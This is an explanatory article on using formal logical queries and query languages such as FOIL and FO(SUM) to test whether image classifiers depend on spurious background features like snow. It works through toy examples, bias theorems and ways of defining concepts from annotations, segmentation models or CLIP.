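# Formal queries for testing whether an image classifier relies on the background

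## What is a spurious background feature, and what is a formal query?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "wolf" or "husky". It can return the right label for the wrong reason. If nearly every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow, the classifier may respond to the snow and hardly at all to the animal, and so label a husky on a ski slope "wolf". The snow is then a spurious background feature. A formal query is a stricter way to find such a fault than inspecting pictures by eye. Someone writes the suspected fault as a logical formula, and a computer determines whether any input makes the formula true.

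### How a classifier picks up the background

A computer stores a photograph as a long list of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which turn this list into one score per label and output the label with the highest score. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) treats the network as an encoder followed by a head. The encoder turns the pixels into a second list of numbers, the embedding, which represents the image at a higher level. The head turns the embedding into scores.

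Developers train an image classifier on labelled photographs instead of writing out the steps from pixels to scores. The training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network until its scores mostly agree with the labels. If snow correlates with the label "wolf" in the training photographs, detecting white ground lowers the error just as detecting muzzles does, and it may be easier to learn. Snow is then a confounding feature, which is a property that correlates with a class in the training images but isn't part of what defines the class. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give background, texture and secondary objects as examples. They call such correlations "spurious" because they tend to change when the data change. For example, photographs of wolves in a zoo in July would have no snow in the background.

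A confounding feature is a property of the photographs, and a classifier trained on them may or may not use it. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found both outcomes on the same data. In PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images, about a fifth of the horse pictures carry a small tag giving their source. Two classifiers had excellent test accuracy on the collection, but a deep neural network relied on the horse and rider, while a classifier of an older design relied mainly on the tag. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened markedly, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

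The "Clever Hans" in their title was a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans relied on his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face.

A classifier's accuracy can depend heavily on how strongly the background and the class go together in training. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, measured this on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds and the background is either water or land. They trained a simple classifier on embeddings from CLIP, a widely used network that learned from pictures and their captions. They reported average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among groups of test images sorted by label and background. When 95% of the training birds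 appeared on their usual background, the classifier reached 79.8% on average and 61.6% in the worst group. When all of them did, the figures were 62.4% and 24.5%. Guessing between two labels gives 50%, so something is misleading a classifier that scores 24.5%, most likely the background. After Zaazou and Thomas retrained CLIP's encoder on birds pasted onto random backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose to 91.8% even when every training bird appeared on its usual background.

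Ordinary testing tends to miss this, because developers usually hold back part of the same collection as test images, and those images share the confounding feature. Suppose 95 of every 100 wolves stand in snow and 95 of every 100 huskies do not. A program that detects only snow then scores 95%. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, measured the effect in a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", partly by meaningless header words such as "Posting". It scored 94.0% on held-back posts and 57.3% on web pages collected separately. A second version, trained after many of the misleading words were removed, scored 88.6% and 69.0%, so the usual test would have favored the version that did worse on the separate web pages.

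Recent models still have this problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that, like CLIP, link pictures and text. One of their tests, UrbanCars, shows city cars and country cars against matching or mismatched backgrounds, with matching or mismatched objects nearby. Two models with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, the standard general test (83.0% and 83.1%), had worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars of 31.2% and 86.4%. Some gap is expected because the two tests are different tasks, but 55 points is large. Larger models did not reliably do better on UrbanCars. When models differed only in size, the larger versions scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars, though UrbanCars scores rose about as often as they fell.

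Worst-group accuracy is a better measure than average accuracy, but somebody must suspect the feature beforehand and label the test images for it. It also leaves the cause uncertain, since a low score on UrbanCars may come from the background, the nearby object or both.

### The husky and wolf study

The best-known example of a classifier that relies on the background is one that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made bad. They wanted to test whether explanations from LIME, the method they were introducing for explaining single predictions, would help people notice a bad classifier. For a photograph, LIME divides the picture into patches, greys out random selections of them, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The patches with the largest positive weights are the explanation.

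Researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" where there was snow (or "light background at the bottom") and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. In the other two, the classifier labeled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The number who named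 snow as a feature it might be using rose from 12 to 25, as judged by a majority of three evaluators who read the written answers.

The authors concede that the sample is small. The study also had no group that simply looked at the ten pictures twice, so some of the change may have come from the second look. The larger problem is that the finding depends on people looking at pictures, which leaves it unclear exactly what was tested. The classifier could be responding to snow or to any light patch at the bottom of the frame, and testing it on a picture of a pale beach would help distinguish these hypotheses. The evaluators accepted "snow, background, or equivalent", so the 25 students may not all have had the same idea in mind.

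Inspecting explanations by eye can also miss a spurious feature entirely. The neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues found attending to horse and rider also recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edge of the image. They missed this when they checked its explanations by hand, and found it only with an automated analysis. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports a blinded user study that tested whether explanations let people discover a confounding feature that nobody has told them about.

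### Writing the suspicion as a formula

The formal alternative starts from properties, which are named statements about an image that are either true or false. Let Snow(x) mean "image x has snow in the background", and let Wolf(x) mean "the classifier labels x 'wolf'". Wolf(x) is about the classifier's output, so it can be true of a picture of a husky.

Three words combine properties: "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). "If A then B", written A → B, is shorthand for "not A, or B", and it is false only when A is true and B is false. Two further phrases, the quantifiers, fix how many inputs a formula is about: "for all x" (∀x) and "there exists an x" (∃x). With these the suspicion about snow becomes a query. In words: is there an image with snow that the classifier does not label "wolf"? In symbols:

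∃x ( Snow(x) ∧ ¬Wolf(x) )

A witness is an x that makes the formula true. A formula is satisfiable if it has a witness and unsatisfiable if it has none. A solver is a program that either finds a witness or proves that there is none.

This query is the negation of the rule "the classifier labels every image with snow 'wolf'", or ∀x ( Snow(x) → Wolf(x) ). The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the general principle that a formula holds in every case exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. Testing a rule therefore means searching for an input that breaks it, called a counterexample. Here, a single snowy image labeled "husky" would refute the rule, while snowy images labeled "wolf" would prove it only if they included every snowy image.

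Unlike with most rules, a counterexample here is a good sign, because a classifier that can tell the animals apart should label some snowy pictures "husky". It is worrying if no counterexample exists, but this doesn't prove that the classifier depends on snow. A program that labels everything "wolf" would give the same result without responding to snow at all. In the exact sense, a classifier depends on snow if changing only the snow can change its label.

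Queries can be checked by hand on a toy classifier with three yes/no features: snow (S), a long muzzle (M) and a collar (C). It outputs "wolf" if S holds, or if M holds without C, and "husky" otherwise. Four of the eight possible inputs have snow, and all four get the label "wolf", so the query above is unsatisfiable. A different rule, "every input with the label 'wolf' has a long muzzle", can be tested with a query for an input that has the label "wolf" but no long muzzle. The input with snow, no long muzzle and no collar is a witness, so the rule is false.

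A classifier with n yes/no features has 2ⁿ possible inputs, so checking every one quickly becomes infeasible. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) makes this the central technical problem of FOIL, a logical language for querying classifiers. Its opening example is a bank's loan model with seven yes/no features. The user asks whether any married person without children gets the loan, and the system answers yes. In FOIL the query is ∃x ( Pos(x) ∧ (⊥,⊥,⊥,⊥,0,1,⊥) ⊆ x ). Pos(x) means that the model accepts x, the 0 and the 1 set "has children" to no and "is married" to yes, and each ⊥ leaves a feature open. The snow query has the same form. In the paper's experiments on decision trees, which classify inputs through a branching series of yes/no questions, no query took longer than 2.5 seconds, although the largest trees had 350 features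 and so more than 10¹⁰⁵ possible inputs. The program analyzed the tree's structure without listing the inputs.

This speed depends on the model and the query. No known method solves every satisfiability problem efficiently, though solvers often handle very large formulas in practice. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) proved in *ExplAIner* that some FOIL queries are extremely hard even on decision trees, and that FOIL cannot express a query for the smallest set of features that determines a prediction. Their replacement language can express that query. For decision trees and some richer kinds of model, a fixed query in the new language needs only a fixed number of calls to a solver. Both languages assume that inputs consist of yes/no features. A photograph consists of pixels, and no pixel is labelled "snow", so using a query on images requires some way of relating pixels to such features.

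Mangal and colleagues wrote rules for image classifiers all the same. One states that if the classifier outputs "truck", then wheels are more strongly present in the image than ears; they describe a model that obeys it as predicting "truck" for the "right" reasons. They also made explicit something that ∀x and ∃x leave unsaid, namely which x count. This is the scope of the query, and it can be of three kinds:

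- **A dataset.** The query ranges over a finite set of images, such as a test set. If there is no witness, then none of these images is one, and other images remain an open matter.
- **A region.** The query ranges over every point within stated bounds, usually infinitely many. The region may be a set of similar pictures, but it often lies in the embedding space, where the checking is easier.
- **All inputs.** The query ranges over every possible combination of pixel values. Most such combinations are meaningless noise, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* points out, so a witness may be a picture that no camera would ever take.

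A witness in a dataset is also a witness among all inputs, but a witness among all inputs may not be in the dataset. A proof that covers all inputs also covers every dataset, but a proof that covers one dataset may not extend to all inputs.

A query about all inputs in a stated scope is a global check. A local check concerns the prediction on one input, for example whether a particular husky would still be labeled "wolf" with grass behind it. LIME's explanations were local, but the students had to judge the whole classifier.

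## When exactly does a classifier depend on the background?

A classifier depends on snow if changing only the snow can change its label. With f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to input x, the query for this is

∃x ∃y ( x and y differ only in S ∧ f(x) ≠ f(y) )

A witness here is a pair of inputs. There are only four pairs to check for the toy classifier, which outputs "wolf" when there is snow (S), or when there is a long muzzle (M) and no collar (C).

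| Muzzle | Collar | Label without snow | Label with snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | no | wolf | wolf |
| long | yes | husky | wolf |
| short | no | husky | wolf |
| short | yes | husky | wolf |

Snow changes the label in three of the four rows. Each row covers two inputs, so the prediction depends on snow for 6 of the 8 possible inputs. In the remaining row, the animal has a long muzzle and no collar, and the classifier labels it "wolf" with or without snow.

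One such row is enough to prove dependence. The figure of 6 in 8 gives a rough idea of how much the snow matters, but it counts all eight inputs equally, and some may be more common than others in real photographs. If nine in ten photographed animals had a long muzzle and no collar, snow would affect the label of only one animal in ten.

### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Someone with one photograph in hand usually wants to know why that photograph got its label. One kind of answer is a sufficient reason. This is a set R of the input's features that guarantees the label, whatever values the other features take, and that contains nothing superfluous:

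∀y ( y agrees with x on R → f(y) = f(x) ), and this fails for every smaller part of R.

The other kind is a contrastive reason. This is a set K of features whose change can alter the label while everything else stays the same, again with nothing superfluous:

∃y ( y agrees with x outside K ∧ f(y) ≠ f(x) ), and this fails for every smaller part of K.

Take an image with snow, a long muzzle and no collar, which the toy classifier labels "wolf". Snow alone guarantees the label, so {S} is a sufficient reason. The long muzzle and missing collar guarantee it together but not separately, so {M, no C} is also a sufficient reason. A sufficient reason can't contain superfluous features, but it doesn't have to be the shortest one, so an input can have reasons of different sizes. Removing only the snow doesn't change the label, because the muzzle and missing collar still guarantee "wolf". To get "husky",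 one has to remove the snow and either shorten the muzzle or add a collar. The contrastive reasons are therefore {S, M} and {S, C}.

The classifier also labels a short-muzzled, collared animal standing in snow "wolf", but this time {S} is the only sufficient reason and the only contrastive one, so nothing about the animal supports the label.

In both images, every contrastive reason shares a feature with every sufficient reason. This is true in general, because the label cannot change unless at least one feature in every sufficient reason changes. An image with several sufficient reasons for "wolf" that share no features therefore needs more changes before the classifier labels it "husky".

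Liu and Lorini (2021) call these two notions abductive and contrastive explanations in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*. Their running example is Alice, an employed woman who rents a flat in the city centre and applies for a loan. The classifier accepts employed applicants who are male or own property, so it rejects her. The only sufficient reason is {not male, not an owner}. The two contrastive reasons are {not male} and {not an owner}, since changing either one would get her the loan.

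### Biased decisions and biased classifiers

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020), which studies discrimination, distinguishes bias in a single decision from bias in a whole classifier. Some features, such as gender, are protected, meaning that decisions should not depend on them. A decision is biased if changing only protected features could change it. A classifier is biased if at least one of its decisions is. If snow is the protected feature, a classifier is biased exactly when it depends on snow in the sense defined above.

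They proved two theorems that connect bias with sufficient reasons:

- A decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature.
- A classifier is biased exactly when at least one sufficient reason for at least one of its decisions contains a protected feature.

The proof about decisions has two cases. If some sufficient reason contains no protected feature, changing the protected features leaves that reason intact, so the label stays the same. If there is no such reason, all the unprotected features together cannot guarantee the label. Otherwise, one could discard superfluous features until a sufficient reason with no protected feature remained. So some change to the protected features must alter the label.

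Suppose a sufficient reason for a classifier's label contains a protected feature. The rest of the reason doesn't guarantee the label on its own, so some input matches the rest of the reason but gets a different label. Setting the protected feature in that input to its value in the reason brings back the original label. The input before and after this change is a pair that differs only in a protected feature but gets different labels.

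On the toy classifier, the label of the short-muzzled animal with a collar in snow is biased, because {S} is its only sufficient reason. The label of the long-muzzled animal without a collar is unbiased, because one of its sufficient reasons, {M, no C}, does not include snow. But {S} is also a sufficient reason for that label, which proves that the classifier is biased. So a single correct prediction can show that the classifier relies on the background for some other image, even if that prediction would stay the same when the background changed.

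The list of reasons needs to be complete. If a program returned only {S} for the long-muzzled animal, a reader would wrongly conclude that the label depended on the snow. Darwiche and Hirth raise this problem with an earlier algorithm that could miss some sufficient reasons. They also suggest viewing LIME, the patch-based method from the husky study, as approximating sufficient reasons. On that view, a highlighted patch of snow may be only one of several reasons for the label.

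Contrastive reasons avoid this problem. Liu and Lorini proved that a decision is biased exactly when at least one of its contrastive reasons consists only of protected features. The short-muzzled animal has the contrastive reason {S}. The long-muzzled one has {S, M} and {S, C}, which both include a feature of the animal. Alice's rejection was biased if gender is protected, because {not male} is a contrastive reason for it.

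Testing protected features one at a time can miss bias. One of Darwiche and Hirth's example classifiers admits students with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich hometown. He is still admitted if only his gender or only his hometown is changed, but he is rejected if both are, so the decision is biased. An image classifier could behave the same way if snow and pine trees were each enough for it to label a photograph "wolf". Erasing only the snow or only the trees would then leave the label unchanged.

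The opposite can happen too. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier in which flipping either of two features reverses the decision, but flipping both leaves it unchanged. If both features belonged to the background, replacing the whole background might not reveal that the classifier depends on it. The definition of bias handles both cases because it covers every way of changing the protected features, which a few edited photographs cannot do.

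It's also possible to describe all the biased decisions at once. Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, give a formula for them: take the inputs that get a certain label, and remove those that would get it whatever the protected features were. The toy classifier outputs "wolf" when S ∨ (M ∧ ¬C) is true, and it does so with or without snow when M ∧ ¬C is true. Removing the second set from the first leaves

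S ∧ (¬M ∨ C)

which covers three inputs. No input gets "husky" both with and without snow, so all three "husky" predictions are biased as well, and the total is again 6. The "husky" predictions are easy to overlook, since the suspicion was about wolves. A husky on grass gets the right label from this classifier, but would lose it in snow.

Adding the condition C to the formula then gives S ∧ C, so every collared animal standing in snow gets "wolf" only because of the snow. Darwiche and Marquis do the same with a model of college admissions. They ask which applicants failed the entrance exam and still got in only because of a rich hometown, and find that these are the ones with both good grades and work experience.

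### From one column to thousands of pixels

These theorems hold for any set of yes/no features, whatever the reason for protecting them, so we can reuse them with the background as the protected set. This works on the toy classifier, where snow is a single input, just as gender is a single column in a table of applicants. In a photograph, however, the snow covers thousands of pixels, and if we protect all of them, the definitions no longer match what people mean by relying on the background.

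Reasons made of pixels are hard to interpret. Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, describes a neural network that told the digits 0 and 1 apart in images of 16 by 16 pixels with 98.74% accuracy. For one correctly labelled image of a 0, a sufficient reason consisted of 3 of the 256 pixels. The network labels any image in which those three pixels are white as a 0, even if the other pixels show a 1. This result about the network is exact, but it is hard to relate to the shape of a zero.

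A more serious difficulty is that "changing only the background" now allows far too much. Someone could paint a large wolf behind a small husky. A classifier that ignored snow completely might well switch to "wolf", and reasonably so, but its original decision would count as biased under the definition. Meaningless noise is also allowed. Darwiche reports on two networks of the same design that distinguished the digit 1 from the digit 2. In the less accurate one (96.93%), switching the label required changing 3.62 pixels on average and never more than 13. In the other (98.18%), the figures were 11.77 and 27. The averages are over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, nearly all of them noise, so they are a poor guide to real digits, but the maximums apply to real digits too. With thousands of background pixels available, some combination of changes would probably switch almost any label. If so, nearly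 every decision would count as biased, and the definition would no longer separate good classifiers from bad ones.

The background also occupies different pixels in different photographs, whereas gender is in the same column for every applicant. A pixel near the top left corner may show snow in one photograph and an ear in the next. If one marks the background pixels in a single photograph, the theorem about decisions holds for that photograph. The theorem about classifiers does not carry over, because its proof finds some other input in which the protected feature matters, and there the same pixels may show the animal. The theorem would therefore prove only that the label depends on certain pixel positions, which is true of any useful classifier.

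Finally, a yes/no column has only one alternative value, but a snowy background has many, such as grass, sand or a carpet. A classifier might keep the label "wolf" on sand and drop it on grass. Snow may also brighten the animal's fur, in which case editing only the background leaves some evidence of snow in the picture.

It therefore seems better to apply the definitions to a property, Snow(x), than to pixels. The theorems then hold exactly, provided snow can vary independently of the other properties. The hard part is then defining Snow(x) and deciding which changes to it count.

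### Four claims about snow

The sentence "the classifier labels it 'wolf' because of the snow" can mean several things, and people often run them together:

1. Snow goes with the label "wolf" in the data.
2. Snow is enough for the label: ∀x ( Snow(x) → Wolf(x) ).
3. Snow is needed for the label: ∀x ( Wolf(x) → Snow(x) ).
4. Snow has some influence on the label: there is a pair of inputs that differ only in snow and get different labels.

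The claim about the data can be true of any classifier, given a suitable collection of photographs. Small classifiers built from the same three features show how much the other claims differ when all eight inputs are possible.

| The classifier outputs "wolf" when there is | Enough? | Needed? | Some influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything at all | yes | no | no |
| snow, or a long muzzle without a collar | yes | no | yes |
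| snow and a long muzzle | no | yes | yes |
| at least two of: snow, long muzzle, no collar | no | no | yes |
| a long muzzle | no | no | no |

The classifier in the last row ignores snow, but if every long-muzzled animal in a collection stood in snow and no other animal did, snow would correlate perfectly with its "wolf" label. The classifier that requires two features out of three is probably closest to a real network, which adds up many pieces of evidence. Changing only the snow would change its label on 4 of the 8 inputs, but a search for a rule such as "snow always gives 'wolf'" would find counterexamples, which might give the false impression that the classifier doesn't depend on snow.

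"Needed" also has a local meaning. Darwiche and Hirth call a feature necessary for a decision if it appears in every sufficient reason for that decision, and show that changing only that feature always changes the decision. In the main toy classifier, snow is necessary in this sense for the decision about the short-muzzled animal with a collar, although it isn't needed for the label "wolf" in general.

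If snow is enough for "wolf" and at least one input gets "husky", then snow has influence, because the "husky" input has no snow and adding snow must change its label. The earlier query for a snowy image with a label other than "wolf" could not rule out a program that labels everything "wolf", but a single "husky" does. Similarly, if snow is needed for "wolf" and at least one input gets "wolf", then snow has influence, because removing the snow from that input must change its label.

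Both arguments assume that the altered input is within the query's scope. Liu and Lorini allow the input space to have gaps, because some combinations of features cannot occur (their example is an input that is both male and pregnant). These gaps can change whether a classifier counts as depending on a feature. Suppose the scope of the toy query contains only a long-muzzled animal without a collar in snow, which the classifier labels "wolf", and a short-muzzled animal with a collar on grass, which it labels "husky". The two inputs differ in all three features, so no pair differs only in snow, and by the definition the classifier does not depend on snow within this scope. For the same reason, it does not depend on the muzzle or the collar, even though snow alone predicts both labels, as does the muzzle alone.

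In the husky study's training photographs, snow was confounded with the animal's label. The stronger the confounding, the fewer pairs of images the data contain that could reveal whether a classifier depends on the background, so someone has to create the missing images. LIME does this crudely by greying out patches, so its results provide evidence of influence on the classifier that a table of labels and backgrounds cannot.

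### Writing the questions in FOIL

Each of these questions could have its own program, or people could write the questions in a formal language and let a general procedure search for the answers. FOIL, a logical language from Arenas and colleagues, takes the second approach for classifiers with yes/no features and two labels. It needs only two basic predicates. Pos(x) means that x is a complete input with the positive label, here "wolf". The other predicate, x ⊆ y, means that y agrees with x wherever x has a value. We list the features in the order S, M, C and again use ⊥ for an open feature. The partial input (1,⊥,⊥) then means "snow, and anything else", and (1,⊥,⊥) ⊆ (1,0,1) is true.

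Everything else comes from combining these predicates with "and", "or", "not" and the quantifiers. For example, Full(y), meaning that y leaves nothing open, is short for "every input that extends y is y itself". The claim that snow is enough for "wolf" becomes

∀y ( ( (1,⊥,⊥) ⊆ y ∧ Full(y) ) → Pos(y) )

A similar formula expresses that a partial input y guarantees the label of x:

Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ ∀z ( ( y ⊆ z ∧ Full(z) ) → ( Pos(x) ↔ Pos(z) ) )

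Here ↔ means that both sides are true or both are false. A sufficient reason, as defined above, also requires that no smaller part of y satisfies the same formula.

Dependence is slightly harder to express because FOIL has no symbol for "differ only in snow". Arenas and colleagues define this relation using ⊆. Two inputs match on the muzzle and the collar if every partial setting of those two features that fits one input also fits the other. The query for a biased classifier then checks whether any two complete inputs match on all unprotected features but have opposite labels. Arenas and colleagues warn that this definition leaves out many other forms of bias and unfairness.

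The shortest interesting query is ∃x Pos(x), or "is there a positive input?". If the classifier is a logical formula, this is the satisfiability problem, since a positive input is an assignment of values that makes the formula true. The difficulty depends on how the formula is written. If it is an "and" of conditions, each an "or" of simple facts, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. If it is an "or" of alternatives, each an "and" of simple facts, the problem is easy, because one only has to find an alternative that doesn't contradict itself. The toy classifier, S ∨ (M ∧ ¬C), has this easy form.

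Arenas and colleagues worked out which other combinations of model and query are tractable, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For decision trees, every FOIL query that uses only "there exists", or only "for all", is tractable. The same holds for ordered binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that their branches can merge and they test features in a fixed order.

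Mixing quantifiers can make a query intractable. One example is a query for a stable positive input, which keeps its positive label no matter which single feature changes. Among snowy inputs to the toy classifier, only the one with a long muzzle and no collar qualifies. For decision trees and ordered diagrams in general, the query is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as satisfiability.

Arenas and colleagues define a somewhat richer class of queries, which includes checking whether a given set is a sufficient reason with nothing superfluous. Every query in this class is tractable on perceptrons, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, but some are NP-hard on decision trees and ordered diagrams. This suggests that the ease of interpretation researchers often attribute to decision trees depends on the question asked. Every fixed FOIL query is tractable on a restricted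 kind of ordered diagram, which tests every feature on every path and contains each feature at no more than a fixed number of nodes.

FOIL has no operator for counting, so it cannot express the figure of 6 in 8. Arenas and colleagues list counting among the extensions that a practical language would need. Numerical features are another limitation. Their prototype splits a feature such as age into intervals at the thresholds that appear in the tree and the query, but a neural network has no comparable list of thresholds for each pixel.

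### Query languages for neural networks

*Query Languages for Neural Networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2025) starts from numbers instead of yes/no features. It compares two query languages that differ in how much of the network a query can refer to.

In the black-box language, a query can use only the function F that the network computes from its inputs, and the variables stand for real numbers. One of their examples is

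∀b′ |F(a, b, c) − F(a, b′, c)| < ε

The formula holds if the output for the input (a, b, c) stays within ε of its current value whatever value b′ the second feature takes. If b measured the amount of snow, this would be a local statement that snow hardly affects the output for one image. The tolerance ε is needed because a network outputs scores, and almost any change to the input moves a score slightly. Somebody has to choose ε, and a large value can hide a real effect. Unless the query sets bounds, b′ ranges over all real numbers, including impossible amounts of snow.

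In the white-box language, FO(SUM), the network is a graph of neurons joined by weighted connections. The variables stand for neurons, and a query can add up weights. Grohe and colleagues use it to find neurons whose removal would barely change the output on a given input, or to ask whether the first hidden layer has more than a million neurons. The black-box language cannot express such queries, because networks with different wiring can compute the same function.

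Whether a network depends on snow is determined entirely by the function it computes, so if two networks give the same output on every input, either both depend on snow or neither does. Grohe and colleagues call such queries model-agnostic. If the number of layers is unknown, FO(SUM) can express only trivial model-agnostic queries, whose answer is the same for every network, even though it has access to the whole network. It cannot even express "the output at input 0 is 0". Grohe (2026) gives the intuition in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*. A formula can describe only local patterns in the graph, and one can stretch any connection into a long chain of neurons without changing the function that the network computes.

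When the number of layers and the number of inputs are both fixed, however, Grohe and colleagues proved that FO(SUM) can express every black-box query that uses only linear arithmetic, for networks with a standard piecewise linear design. It can also express some queries that the black-box language cannot, such as whether the average output over an interval is zero. Averages matter for the background because they measure the size of an effect over a range of inputs, as the count of 6 in 8 does for the toy classifier. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (2026) adds recursion to FO(SUM) and concludes that repeated use of these recursive queries can compute every linear black-box query.

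A query that can be written down may still take a lot of computation to answer. The neural counterpart of ∃x Pos(x) is the question of whether a network's output is ever nonzero. Grohe reports that this question is NP-complete even for networks that take one number as input and output one number, if the number of layers is unlimited.

The results are still far from a working tool for photographs. Even a small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, and the translation into FO(SUM) requires the number of inputs to be fixed in advance. Grohe and colleagues present the black-box language mainly as a benchmark for what a query language should be able to express, and call the algorithms for evaluating it "notoriously complex".

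## How is a property such as "snow in the background" turned into something a query can use?

To answer a query about snow, a computer needs a procedure that takes an image and returns whether Snow(x) is true, and nobody knows how to write one as a formula over pixels. Testing for white pixels would fail because sand, walls and fur can also be white, and snow in shadow is often blue. Mangal and colleagues point out that existing verification methods for neural networks are limited to simple robustness properties, such as the label staying the same when the pixels change slightly. This property can be stated in pixels because it doesn't refer to anything in the picture. *CUBIC* (2025), which presents a method for finding biases, also recommends naming the background scenery rather than highlighting pixels when reporting a fault.

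The property therefore has to come from another source, such as human annotators, a segmentation program or a second neural network. In the query language of Mangal and colleagues, the truth of a formula depends on the classifier, the input, and a map from each concept name to a function that measures how strongly the concept is present. They allow any function, and a proof holds only for the function chosen. If the function for "snow" also responds to pale sand, a theorem about "snow" is about both snow and pale sand.

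### Labels and outlines drawn by people

The most direct method is to ask people what is in each picture. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, by Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, used this method for RIVAL10, about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes: bird, car, cat, deer, dog, equine, frog, plane, ship and truck. Each photograph has yes/no labels for 18 attributes, including "wheels", "wings", "long snout", "hairy" and "metallic". It also has a mask, or outline, for the whole object and for each attribute present.

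Collecting the labels and outlines takes a lot of work. The researchers hired workers online and admitted only those who passed a test on 20 images, with a second test for drawing outlines. To check quality, they used images with known answers for about 5% of those they handed out. On these, the yes/no labels had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.84, so about 19 in 100 marked attributes were wrong and workers missed about 16 in 100 of those present. The outlines overlapped the correct ones by 0.745 on average, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two outlines cover. Workers could remove wrongly marked attributes when they drew the outlines, but they outlined only attributes already marked, so this step would not have caught the missed ones.

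Wrong labels and missing labels affect a query differently. Suppose someone searches for a snowy image that the classifier does not label "wolf". If an annotator wrongly marked a meadow as snowy, the search may return a husky in a meadow, and anyone who looks at the picture will notice the mistake. If an annotator missed the snow behind a husky, the search may return nothing, leaving no picture that would reveal the mistake.

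RIVAL10's attributes all describe the object, so someone has to add a label for "snow in the background" or derive it from the area outside the object's mask. The mask shows where the background is but not what it contains. Knowing where the background is was enough for Moayeri, Pope and colleagues to add random noise only inside or only outside the mask and compare how much accuracy fell. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses masks on Waterbirds to decide whether a concept found inside a network belongs to the background. It counts the concept as background if at least 85% of the pixels in the image patches that activate it most strongly lie outside the bird.

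Human labels also cover only the images people have labelled, so they give no value for a new photograph or for a point in the embedding space that no photograph in the collection produces.

### Automatic segmentation

A segmentation program draws the outlines automatically. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and marks everything in the picture that matches it. The model needs 30 milliseconds per image on a fast graphics processor, so searching all of RIVAL10 for one phrase would take about 13 minutes. A later version, *SAM 3.1*, also accepts text prompts.

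To get a background property, one could ask for the regions showing "snow" and "dog", remove the dog's region from the snow's, and call Snow(x) true if snow covers at least, say, a fifth of the image outside the dog. This threshold is arbitrary, and raising it to a quarter would make Snow(x) false for photographs where snow covers between a fifth and a quarter of that area.

SAM 3 makes more mistakes than people do. On its developers' benchmark, which includes many phrases chosen to mislead the model, it scored 54.1, against an estimated 72.8 for humans. The score reflects both how good the outlines are and how well the model or person judges whether the thing is in the picture. For that judgment alone, the correlation with the correct answer was 0.82 for SAM 3 and 0.94 for humans. Snow may well be easier than the average phrase, but we can't tell from this benchmark result.

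Part of the difficulty is that phrases can be ambiguous. Carion and colleagues mention that "mouse" can mean an animal or a device, and that people disagree on whether a mirror includes its frame. It is similarly unclear whether "snow" includes a white mountain on the horizon or flakes on a husky's back. A segmentation model may also mark things that aren't in the picture. *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* (2025) tests for this by replacing an object in a picture with a different one and measuring how much the model still marks when given the original object's name.

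Context could be another source of error. Carion and colleagues write that cues from the entire image are important for recognising whether something is present, and they built a separate component to do this. If that component used skis as evidence of snow, Snow(x) would partly mean "there are skis".

A query can use the resulting masks just as it uses human labels, but a solver that searches over all points in a region would need the segmentation network as part of the problem.

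### Concept vectors from CLIP

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. It was trained to give each image and its caption embeddings that point in similar directions, so an image can be compared directly with a phrase. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for extending this comparison to other image networks, and Mangal and colleagues built their query language on that method.

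To represent the concept "metallic", Mangal and colleagues inserted the word into nearly 70 caption templates, producing captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" and "a blurry photo of a metallic". CLIP's text encoder turns each caption into a list of 512 numbers, and the average of these lists is the concept vector. Averaging makes the vector depend less on any single wording.

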